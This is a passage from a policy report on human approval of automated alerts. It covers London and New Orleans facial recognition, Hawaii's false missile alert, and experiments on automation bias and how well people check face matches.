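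The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the deployments were proportionate, or whether the Met had fulfilled its legal duty to consider equality. They mentioned discrimination only briefly, and the judges found the argument too thin to accept. They also did not name any safeguard missing from the policy, such as approval by a judge. The ruling is therefore good authority that a police force may approve its own deployments under clear rules, but it does not settle whether scanning three million faces to make 962 arrests is justified.

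The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* quotes the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, calling the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety". In June he announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026). Liberty (2026), a human rights group, asked why the Met was expanding live facial recognition before Parliament had passed the strong legislation Rowley said was needed.

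### The audits and the planned law

In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published audits of five police forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces complied better with data protection law when they used live facial recognition than when they searched recorded images. But the regulator still wanted forces to do more to check the software for accuracy and bias, and to make sure they were allowed to use the pictures they compared with passers-by.

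The second problem affects watchlists directly, because they draw on custody photographs. Merseyside Police have avoided facial recognition because they hold about 300,000 custody pictures that they should already have deleted. Unless police delete such pictures, someone they once arrested and released could remain searchable for years.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a new law and an independent oversight body with the power to pause deployments. Forces would have to show, from independent tests, that their software does not discriminate by age, gender or race. The body would also be consulted on a code of practice. The government had already said that the Police Reform Bill would contain the framework, so these remain plans until Parliament passes the bill.

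A power to pause would be useful against a force that repeatedly breaks the rules or uses faulty software, but less useful against a single unjustified deployment, which might be over before the oversight body heard of it. Biometric Update's account of the plan does not mention outside approval of individual deployments.

Twelve civil liberties groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, had asked for such approval in June. They also wanted police to use live facial recognition only when lives are at risk, when detectives are investigating a serious crime, or when someone is missing or has been kidnapped or trafficked. They proposed restrictions near schools, places of worship, health facilities, polling stations and protests.

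Outside approval would probably not slow the police down much in ordinary deployments. The Met carries out about four deployments a week (203 in a year) and plans most of them in advance. A single duty judge could probably handle that many requests. Urgent searches would need an exception, which could follow the transport police's existing procedure, where an inspector starts the search and someone more senior reviews it. Parliament would mainly have to give the review to an outside authority and set a deadline for it.

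Independent approval would probably not have prevented Thompson's misidentification, though. A judge might have approved the London Bridge deployment and its watchlist, which included Thompson's brother, and officers would still have had to tell the brothers apart.

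## New Orleans: automatic camera alerts outside the approval rule

London's police need a senior officer's approval each time they deploy live facial recognition. In New Orleans, a private organisation ran the cameras and sent matches to police officers' phones, so no official had to approve the alerts. Officers received them from early 2023 until April 2025, although a city ordinance required officers to send every facial recognition search to trained examiners and report it to the city council.

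### From a camera to an officer's phone

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the organisation, a non-profit called Project NOLA, in 2009. Its network includes about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, hotels and churches whose owners have agreed to host them. About 200 of the cameras can recognise faces, and most of these are in and around the French Quarter, the centre of the city's tourist trade. Lagarde bought a batch of them with an $87,000 bequest from a local woman, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), the investigation that brought the alerts to national attention.

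Lagarde or another supervisor adds a wanted person's face to the watchlist, and the cameras compare everyone who walks past with it. Until April 2025, the software sent the name and location of any likely match to an app that some city officers had installed on their phones. The officers looked the person up, went to the spot and tried to make an arrest. They could not search the system or change the watchlist themselves, but they could ask Lagarde to. He can also find people by their clothing and pull up recordings of a person from the past 30 days.

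In 2023 Project NOLA described its database as holding more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". The lists that trigger alerts seem to be much shorter, with about 250 people in December 2025, according to WWNO's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), a National Public Radio report. Police agencies are looking for some of these people, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime.

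### The rule for police searches

The city council had banned facial recognition outright in December 2020. A month earlier, the local news site The Lens had revealed that detectives were getting face searches through the FBI and the state police while the city denied using the technology. The police chief at the time said he had not known about it, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020).

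In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the council let police use facial recognition again, but only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. A detective has to send a still picture to a state-run centre in Baton Rouge, where examiners use software to compare it with a database. They return a match only if at least two examiners agree. Police have to include the search in their reports to the council. They may not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool" in public places.

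The original proposal for these safeguards also required a judge to approve each request. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council dropped this requirement because the judges said they did not yet understand the technology well enough. That was a fair objection, but the council could have delayed the searches until someone had briefed the judges, rather than allowing them without a judge's approval.

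Between October 2022 and the Post's investigation, the official procedure helped in only one case that led to an arrest. Investigators complained that it was slow and often found no match. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests from early 2023. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the state's examiners identify unknown faces, while Project NOLA's alerts give officers the location of a known person. Even so, detectives who needed quick results had an obvious reason to prefer Project NOLA.

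### What the police records left out

Nobody can verify the figure of 34 arrests, because it comes from Project NOLA's Facebook posts and the city kept no count. The Post found that at least four people arrested with the network's help faced only non-violent charges, which the ordinance did not cover. In most of the arrests for which the Post obtained detailed records, officers did not mention facial recognition in their reports. They left all of the cases out of the reports to the council.

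These gaps also make it impossible to tell how often the software picked the wrong person. That matters because false alerts can outnumber correct ones when few of the people passing a camera are wanted.

In one theft case, Lagarde helped police both identify the suspect and find him. A detective looking for a man who had snatched a mobile phone sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. Lagarde searched by clothing, found earlier footage with a better view of the man's face, and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective then found photographs on social media that matched the man's appearance and tattoos, and police obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist. A few days later a camera recognised him in the French Quarter and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

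Relying on the tattoos and the warrant was sound police work, and it makes a mistaken arrest less likely. But the warrant authorised the man's arrest, not scanning every face in the French Quarter to find him. The police report said that Lagarde had helped to identify him but did not mention facial recognition or the alert, so a defence lawyer reading it would not have known to question the software. David Barnes, a police sergeant who oversees legal research, replied that the detective had asked only for video and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates his technology's role.

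### Was it a search or a tip?

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, the police chief, suspended the alerts two months after the Post began asking for records and before it published its findings in May 2025. A captain had identified the alerts as a possible problem during a review. On 8 April Kirkpatrick told Lagarde by email to keep them off until she was certain that officers could use the app without breaking the law or department policy. She also announced a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had resulted and how often the matches were wrong. The department has apparently not published the results.

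A police spokesman said the department did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" the use of Project NOLA's artificial intelligence. Jason Williams, the district attorney, who had championed the 2020 ban as a councilman, gave a better defence. He argued that Lagarde ringing an officer to report a crime in a certain street is no different from a neighbour ringing to report one she has seen from her window.

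His comparison works for a single unexpected call, since police cannot be expected to ignore a citizen who has seen a wanted murderer. But officers had installed an app to receive these alerts, and detectives had sent Lagarde pictures and asked for his help. The 2020 ordinance drew this distinction by letting the city use evidence from facial recognition only if it was "not generated by, with the knowledge of, or at the request of the City". If that clause survived the changes of 2022, it would allow a stranger's tip but not a match that a detective had requested. It would probably also exclude an alert sent through an app that an officer had installed to receive it, because the officer would know where it came from.

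In his defence, Lagarde says he answers to the people who host his cameras, who can unplug them if he abuses their trust. That gives hosts real power, and unplugging a camera would work faster than a lawsuit. But a host such as a bar owner doesn't know who is on the watchlist or which alerts were wrong, and people walking past don't have this power. Lagarde also says he asks police for a case number with every facial recognition request. A case number helps to show that an investigation exists, but not that the ordinance allows the search.

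### The jail escape of May 2025

On 16 May 2025, five weeks after the pause, ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail. They pulled a cell door off its track while the only guard watching their unit was away getting food, and left through a hole behind a toilet. Staff discovered the escape hours later, during a headcount at about 8:30 a.m., according to the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch.

The sheriff's office sent the men's names and photographs to local police forces. Lagarde began entering them two hours later and got matches immediately, according to WVUE's *Project NOLA says NOPD opted out of automatic alerts* (2025). Cameras had recorded two of the fugitives, Kendell Myles and Corey Boyd, near the corner of Canal and Bourbon Streets. State police arrived within minutes, after the pair had split up, and caught Myles near a hotel in the French Quarter. Boyd walked out of the area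 the cameras covered.

Police arrested Boyd four days later. Clare Duffy reports for CNN, in *This controversial technology is helping to find the escaped New Orleans inmates*, that Project NOLA had tracked him towards a housing complex where it had no cameras, and that the group says its information about his likely location contributed to the arrest. By the following Thursday police had recaptured five of the ten escapees, according to an ABC News report carried by radio station KJLH. News reports credit the cameras with leads on two of them.

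The cameras picked two faces out of the crowds on Bourbon Street, which officers on foot would have found very hard. Officers still had to get there, recognise Myles and stop him, and find Boyd without a live picture. Lagarde says police would have caught both men that morning if he had received the list sooner. He may be right, but then the remedy is to notice escapes sooner and pass on the photographs faster. As in Brussels in 2016, sending the message took longer than the action that followed.

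Kirkpatrick called the escape "the exact reason facial recognition technology is so critical" and said the ordinance allowed its use in such an event. The escape supports a strong case for live searches in an emergency, because police had ten named men, good photographs and an obvious danger, with several of the men facing murder charges. The case for searching without approval is much weaker, because a judge could have spent 15 minutes of the two hours before Lagarde entered the names approving a search for all ten that limited who was sought and for how long, as EU law requires.

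The escape is also poor evidence that the pause put anyone in danger, because the state police still received Lagarde's automatic alerts that morning and made the arrest. Lagarde has argued in an article published by the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local anti-crime group, that a pause causes delays and sometimes deaths.

Supporters of the network also cite the attack of 1 January 2025, in which a driver killed 14 people on Bourbon Street. According to the same article, Project NOLA's footage helped officers trace the attacker's movements and confirm that he had acted alone. The help seems to have come from ordinary recordings, which need no watchlist. An independent report on the city's security after the attack suggested drones and a better control room but did not recommend facial recognition.

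### What the pause left running

Kirkpatrick's order stopped one route by which matches reached the police. The others stayed open.

| Route | After April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Automatic alerts to city officers' phones | Suspended |
| Automatic alerts to state police and federal agencies | Continued |
| Calls, texts and emails from Project NOLA's staff to city police | Continued |
| Camera footage for city detectives | Continued |
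| City officers' requests to find a person from a photograph | Continued until at least November 2025 |

The department confirmed to WVUE that the pause covered only real-time alerts. Lagarde told WWNO in December that he still sent city police "unsolicited" tips because he keeps track of whom they are looking for. An officer who gets such a call learns the same name and location that the app used to send.

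Evidence for the last row comes from emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer and critic of the network, obtained through public records requests. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the emails. On 5 November 2025 Lagarde told a detective that he had fulfilled her request and "reactivated your account". Another officer wanted footage from before a robbery that showed a man, already in custody, wearing a particular bag. Wollenweber complained about officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA, but the department dismissed his complaints, saying that this was not a "use" of facial recognition.

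The police department has no facial recognition software of its own, and even the official procedure is to send a photograph to someone else. The ordinance therefore restricts very little if asking someone else to run a search does not count as using facial recognition.

Wollenweber also told Stanley that the system relied on shared accounts and that most cameras had predictable passwords. If so, even a complete log might not show who ordered a search.

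### A proposal that would have gone further

After the Post's report, two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed legalising live facial recognition. Their proposal would have let police contract with Project NOLA or build their own system. French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, lists the permitted purposes as finding missing people and investigating 49 crimes, including murder, purse snatching and possessing drugs with intent to sell. Supporters cited the jail escape, but few of the searches the proposal allowed would have involved an emergency.

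The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, called the proposal unconstitutional in a letter to the city. The proposal forbade using the data for immigration enforcement, but a Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August 2025 made it a crime for local officials to refuse certain federal immigration requests. Council member JP Morrell said he would vote no for this reason. After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the proposal in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), and the council never voted on it.

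Kirkpatrick still wanted the city to run its own system because, as she told WWNO, "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Lagarde replied that a private operator could refuse to search for immigrants on the federal government's behalf. The ACLU of Louisiana doubts this, since federal agents could subpoena his data. Kirkpatrick has the better argument on accountability, because a council can question a police chief and cut her budget. But a city system would give state and federal officials one more database to demand, and Lagarde's promise does not remove the risk that they will demand his.

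The council did not act, so the private arrangement stayed in place. In January 2026 a telephone poll of 800 residents found that 67% supported police use of facial recognition, including 72% of black and 60% of white residents (Biz New Orleans' *NOPD Satisfaction Rating Increases for 3rd Year* (2026)). The published results do not separate support for identifying a robber from support for continuously scanning a street, so they are weak evidence of support for live alerts.

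In August the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones. In September New Orleans declined to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*, 2026). Neither decision dealt with Project NOLA. Also in September, The Lens' opinion article *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) still counted the network among the city's surveillance systems and argued that nobody had been held accountable for the breach of the ordinance. No court appears to have ruled on the alerts.

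### Why the emergency tool runs every day

Project NOLA's cameras compare every face they capture against a list, whether or not there is an emergency. A jailbreak only adds ten entries to that list. The cameras keep comparing faces after police catch the last fugitive, and no law requires Lagarde to remove anyone from the list.

He told WWNO that his staff use the system "every day, practically all day", with hundreds of matches on busy days. The Metropolitan Police in London recorded 2,077 alerts in a year, so 300 matches in one day would equal about seven and a half weeks of London alerts. This comparison is rough because the same person can set off several cameras. *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a critical essay in Current Affairs, reports that the network's website also offers businesses an alarm for "a known shoplifter or blacklisted person".

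The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would close part of the gap. A lieutenant would have to approve each search in writing, except when officers reasonably believed that a missing person was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Officers would log requests and uses, including those that go through "any outside entity". They would remove a person's data once they no longer needed it for the investigation, unless a warrant for a listed crime was still outstanding. The policy would clearly cover sending Lagarde a photograph, but it might not cover a match that he volunteered. The department also cannot make a private group delete anything without the group's agreement.

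Other cities have had similar problems with searches run through outside agencies. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them without a formal policy, and paused their use of the technology in February 2026 after a public outcry. In New York, a watchdog found 98 approved police requests to the federal border agency over two years, with no recorded refusals and little explanation of why the requests were approved. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that the watchdog recommended formal authorisation and auditable records for searches through outside agencies.

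That recommendation suits requests, because an officer can wait for approval before making one. Unrequested alerts need a rule for what officers do when they receive them. Officers should be free to act on a warning that an escaped prisoner is nearby, provided that they record where it came from and check the person's identity before an arrest. But police choose to connect to a continuous feed, so the city could require approval for the connection, a list of the people sought and an expiry date. For the jail escape, the list would have had ten names, each removed when that prisoner was recaptured.

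## Whether the person approving catches the error: Hawaii's missile alert and experiments

Requiring a person to approve an automated alert helps only if that person notices when the alert is wrong. On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a message to phones, televisions and radios across the state saying that a ballistic missile was on its way. The software had asked him to confirm the message, and he clicked yes. There was no missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

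### A drill that sounded real

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) is an investigator's presentation to the commissioners of the FCC, the regulator that had looked into BART's phone cut. It describes a surprise drill at the change of shift that morning. At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor called the day shift's three warning officers, pretended to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used wording meant for a real attack, including "this is not a drill".

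The day supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was for the night shift, so nobody was supervising the officers who took the call. Two understood that it was an exercise. The third, at the alert terminal, later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 he chose the live missile alert from a menu of templates and confirmed it. The others realised what had happened a minute later, when his phone sounded the alarm.

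The officer refused to speak to investigators, so Wiley could not rule out that he knew it was a drill and picked the wrong template. The FCC's final report accepted that he believed the threat was real, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

### Why the prompt added no check

The prompt read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The software displayed the same words before test and real messages, and did not show the text of the message again. Officers also used the same log-in and menu for both. The agency ran this drill regularly, so officers had probably got used to clicking yes.

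A clearer prompt would help someone who means to send a test but picks the wrong menu option. Wiley found that other warning software commonly puts live alerts behind a separate log-in or in a separate application, and marks test screens with colours or watermarks. But if the officer believed a missile was coming, he meant to send a real warning and would have said yes to any prompt asking if he was sure.

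The screen can catch a false belief only if it makes the person check that belief against another source. The software could have prompted the officer to ring Pacific Command back, or to have a colleague confirm what the caller had said. Either check would have worked that morning, because Pacific Command knew nobody had launched a missile and both colleagues had heard the word "exercise".

A confirmation screen for closing a metro might therefore state that the order is live, that it will shut all 69 stations, and that it is based on one unconfirmed phone call. It should also make refusing as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A screen with one large "approve" button and a form for every refusal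 would push people towards approving.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency's director told the governor about the error two minutes after the alert went out. Most of the delay came afterwards.

| Time | What the agency did | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:12 | Discovered the error, told the governor and the military, cancelled the alert | 5 |
| 8:12–8:27 | Rang counties and broadcasters, posted a correction on social media | 15 |
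| 8:27–8:31 | Chose a type of message for the correction and consulted the federal emergency agency | 4 |
| 8:31–8:45 | Wrote the correction and sent it to phones and broadcasters | 14 |

Cancelling the alert at 8:12 only told the network to stop repeating it. Cancellation did not remove the message from phones that had already received it, and it did not send an all-clear. For that, the agency needed a new message, and nobody had prepared one. The officer could send the false alert from a template within two minutes of the call, while his colleagues had to work out what kind of message a correction was and then write it. (The governor could not post a correction sooner because he did not know his Twitter password.)

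As in Brussels, officials knew what to tell people well before they managed to tell them. A ready-made correction would have saved most of the 18 minutes after 8:27. If staff had sent it as soon as they discovered the error, it could have reached phones by about 8:10.

### What Hawaii changed

By the end of January the agency had written a correction template and stopped its missile drills. It had also decided that supervisors must get advance notice of any future drill, and that two officers must log in and validate every alert and test. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC testimony to a Senate committee, McGinnis (2018) concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer believed the threat was real.

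Adding two-person approval to the software took longer. The state's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), found that the program could not require two people to log in and that only some shifts had required two people to send a missile alert. In mid-February Hara rated the work on two-person approval as half finished, and work on a separate computer for drills had not begun.

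Some broadcasters had not relayed the alert because their equipment did not forward such messages automatically. McGinnis reported that, as one of the changes, it would do so in future. That is sensible for a real missile, but it removes a possible pause before an alert is broadcast. It also makes the check at the agency even more important, because nobody after the agency has the job of questioning an alert.

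### How well people check a face match

The officer in Hawaii trusted a recorded voice, whereas a person who checks face matches judges a computer's output and can get it wrong simply because similar strangers are hard to tell apart.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people spot false face matches without knowing the machine's verdict. They used four commercial face-matching programs to find pairs of pictures of different people that the programs would wrongly accept as the same person. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged nine such pairs and three genuine matches.

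The volunteers caught over 90% of the false matches that appeared at the programs' loosest setting, but only about 80% of those that appeared at the strictest. The false matches that remain at a stricter setting show people who look more alike. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, which in an emergency could mean letting a wanted person go.

Such a check would still be useful. In the earlier example, cameras scan 100,000 people and send nine correct alerts and ten wrong ones. A checker who catches 80% of the wrong alerts and accepts two-thirds of the correct ones would pass six correct alerts and two wrong ones. An alert that passes the check would have a 75% chance of being right, up from 47% without it. Police in a smoky station could do worse than the volunteers, who had good pictures and no time limit.

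When police search recorded footage, the software may return a list of possible matches, which is harder to check than a single match. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people a passport photograph and the eight most similar faces that software had found among more than a million. Half of the lists included an older picture of the same person. Participants had 18 seconds to find that picture or decide that it was not there.

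| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers used this kind of software at work, yet they did no better than untrained people, and long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits. The specialists did much better, but there were only seven of them, and the experiment could not separate the effect of their training from natural talent.

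*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes research in which more accurate face recognition programs made the examiner's task harder, because the wrong faces on their lists of possible matches looked more like the right one. Longer lists also led examiners to choose more wrong faces and find fewer right ones. In Michigan, an examiner chose the ninth face on a list of 243 before police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. An officer searching for a gunman would probably do better with a list of ten.

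### How the machine's answer sways people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To measure it, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge whether each of 12 pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, unrelated to the correct answer, saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different.

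Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs that showed different people when the pairs were labelled "same person" and 17% when they were labelled "different people". Volunteers who saw no label accepted 19%. The "same person" label led volunteers to accept pairs with less similarity, but the labels did not make them worse at seeing differences between faces.

That matters for live facial recognition because every alert is labelled "same person". Police never see the thousands of faces that the software classifies as different.

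Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, added time pressure by showing 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After every pair, the participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated program's answer and then answered again. They knew the program was right 92.3% of the time.

Seeing the program's answer raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Copying the program every time would have scored 92.3%, so they must have overruled many of its correct answers. They also sometimes abandoned their own correct answers when the program was wrong. People who had guessed switched to its wrong answer in 33% of cases, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain.

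People changed their answers more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one, but it is less clear that haste made them accept more of the program's mistakes. On the pairs the program got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% after a ten-second look and by about 45% after a two-second one. That difference was not statistically significant, and the program made only two mistakes at each speed.

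Automated advice sways experts too, though apparently less. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

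Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. An officer who would have to explain a wrongful arrest has more reason to look carefully than an online worker earning a small fee. But an officer also has less time, and White and colleagues' experiment with passport officers shows that doing a job every day does not by itself make people good at it.

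### A second, independent person

Hawaii's remedy was to add a second checker. The table applies Edakoth and colleagues' results to the nine correct and ten wrong alerts, assuming that the two checkers' errors are independent.

| Who has to accept the match | Correct alerts that pass | Wrong alerts that pass | Chance that a passed alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| One checker | 6 | 2 | 75% |
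| Both of two checkers | 4 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Either of two checkers | 8 | 3.6 | 69% |

Requiring both people to agree removes almost all the wrong alerts, but it also misses five of the nine wanted people. That is a good rule before an arrest but a poor one for deciding whether to look for an abducted child, when either checker's approval should be enough to send an officer.

Real pairs will do worse than the table suggests if the second person knows what the first decided. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. If a sergeant says "it's him" and turns the screen towards a constable, the constable's answer adds little. The AI Act's requirement for two separate verifications is therefore better than a rule that requires only two signatures.

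Two people can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. A second officer's approval would have worked in Hawaii because the first officer's colleagues had heard the word "exercise", which the first officer missed. If the night supervisor had left that word out of the recording, all three might have believed it, and then requiring a second log-in would not have stopped the alert. Calling Pacific Command would have caught either error.

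### Judging before seeing the verdict

A checker can instead judge the evidence first and see the machine's answer afterwards. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version of this on 86 people. In one part, participants saw each pair of faces together with a program's verdict. In another, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The program was right 92.5% of the time.

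People who answered first were better at standing up to the program, but the method missed the cases in which they had made the same mistake as the program. Converted to a rate per 100 mistakes by the program, the results are:

| | Verdict shown with the faces | Answer first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the program's mistake after seeing its verdict | 28 | 12 |
| Made the same mistake alone, so saw no verdict | – | 26 |
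| Total mistakes that got through | 28 | 38 |

Answering first made people more likely to benefit when the program was right, so their overall accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the program's own. The two methods did not differ in overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. This modestly supports the remedy, and it suggests that when a mistake would be serious, checking should continue even after a person and a machine agree.

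In live facial recognition, hiding the software's verdict from the officer has no effect, because an officer who receives two pictures by phone already knows that the software has found a match. The officer can judge independently only if some of the pairs they receive are ones the software did not match.

### Test alerts with known answers

The system would occasionally send the officer a test alert with pictures of two different people, record the officer's answer, and then reveal that it was a test.

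The need to test whether officers notice errors grows as the software improves. In one year, ten of the Met's 2,077 alerts were false, or about one in 200, so an officer could check alerts for months without seeing a wrong one. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people detected mismatched faces less well when even one pair in ten was a mismatch, a much higher rate than the Met's. With so few false alerts, the Met also cannot tell from its ordinary records whether a particular officer would notice one.

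If the Met had added one test for every 20 real alerts, its officers would have received about 104 tests that year. If they had caught 80%, the force could be fairly confident that their true rate was between about 72% and 88%. White and colleagues proposed inserting known matches into lists to measure errors in this way. They also cite studies in which feedback improved people's face matching, so the tests may train officers as well as measure their accuracy. But the evidence for this remedy is indirect, because those studies did not test surprise alerts during real police work.

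Hawaii's missile drill shows how a test can go wrong. A test alert works only if the officer cannot tell it from a real one, which is also what made the drill dangerous. The software must therefore prevent approval of a test from sending a command, and it must show the result before the officer approaches anyone. The system should also stop sending tests once a real emergency begins.

### What the checks cost in seconds

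Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people under no time pressure took five or six seconds to compare two faces. The figures below are estimates based on that time, not measurements from a control room.

| Check | Estimated delay to a real alert |
|---|---|
| Second person beside the first, judging at the same time | 1–3 seconds |
| Second person who judges after the first | 5–6 seconds |
| Second person whom someone has to telephone | 30 seconds or more |
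| Judging before seeing the verdict | None if the two agree, 3–5 seconds if they disagree |
| Test alerts | None, if the system pauses them during emergencies |

A suspect walking at a normal pace covers about eight metres in six seconds, a distance an officer can easily make up. For a missile alert or a metro closure, most of the delay comes from finding the second person. An agency can avoid that delay by always having two people on duty, but it then has to pay both even when there is no emergency.

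### Who takes the blame

A human check can make a faulty system look acceptable. An agency that would not trust software to order arrests may buy it once a rule requires an officer to approve each one. If the officer approves whatever the software proposes, the rule mainly changes who is held responsible for mistakes. The supplier can say its product only gives advice, and the agency can say the officer should have checked more carefully.

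Hawaii partly fits this description. The officer who sent the alert lost his job, according to the Star-Advertiser, although the recording was misleading, his supervisor was absent and the prompt did not distinguish a test from an attack. But two officials resigned, a third was suspended, and both the federal and the state investigations criticised the agency's procedures. Blame extended beyond the officer probably because the error was so public that outsiders investigated it, whereas a mistaken stop on the street rarely gets that attention.

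Defenders of human checks can reply that people do catch machine errors. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers caught at least four in five. Some machine errors are obvious to anyone, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that even very accurate programs sometimes match a man with a woman. It suggests sending people only the cases in which the program's confidence is low. This would save time and use people where they do best, but nobody would then check a high-confidence false match, such as one between two brothers.

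A person also has to be free to act on a doubt. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge suspected that the match was wrong, but nothing required them to let him go, and they questioned him anyway.

Both sides of this argument depend on how often an agency's own checkers stop a wrong alert, which agencies seldom measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people record a reason when they agree with a machine as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. If the audit showed that officers approved 98 of every 100 false test alerts, the agency could no longer reasonably present their approval as a safeguard or blame the officer who happened to approve the next false alert.

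## Software that coordinates transport and cameras: designing the human decision

Participants in the face-matching experiments judged one pair of faces at a time. During an attack on a metro, people have to decide about trains, stations and cameras within minutes, and software could present all these decisions on one screen with a proposed plan. That would shorten chains of messages like the one that delayed the closure order in Brussels, but it would also let an operator delay a train and start a search for somebody's face with the same click.

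### What exists and what is only proposed

Many metro control rooms already link alarms to cameras. When a passenger presses an emergency intercom, the software shows the operator the feed from the nearest camera and perhaps a checklist. The operator then uses other equipment to speak to drivers, hold trains or close gates. Railways usually keep signalling on a separate network because a wrong signalling command could cause a collision.

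The parts of a more automated system exist, but in different places. BART's servers brake trains, California's driverless-car companies reroute fleets when an official sends a message, and Project NOLA's cameras send matches to police phones.

Computers that control physical equipment such as signals, pumps and valves are called operational technology. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries described how operators use AI in these systems in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They reported that small prediction models typically run close to the equipment, where they detect faults or help keep a machine in a safe state. In supervisory systems, AI may also predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators. Large language models, the kind of AI behind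 chatbots, mostly run on office networks, using data exported from the control systems.

An AI agent is software that takes a goal, plans the steps and uses other programs to carry them out. In a metro emergency, an agent could read incoming reports, choose which trains to hold, send the commands and start a camera search. No operator appears to have announced an agent with authority over both trains and police cameras.

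Staff may bring AI into the decision anyway. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of advanced AI in infrastructure, that organisations are adopting generative AI and agents faster than they are developing ways to check them. They also describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records. A controller who pastes an incident report into a public chatbot and asks which stations to close has given software a part in the decision that will not appear in the log.

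### The proposal for bounded autonomy

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes "bounded autonomy" for AI in critical infrastructure, meaning that the AI acts on its own only within limits people set. The paper distinguishes four ways of dividing the work between people and AI.

| Mode | What the person does | Where they would use it | Closest form of authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
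| Fully automated | Nothing during normal operation | Physical corrections too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid | Standing authorisation |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can take over | Steady operation and maintenance | Supervised automation |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action first | Decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring a service | Prior approval |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and unexpected events | Standing authorisation for routine steps, with people making the strategic decisions |

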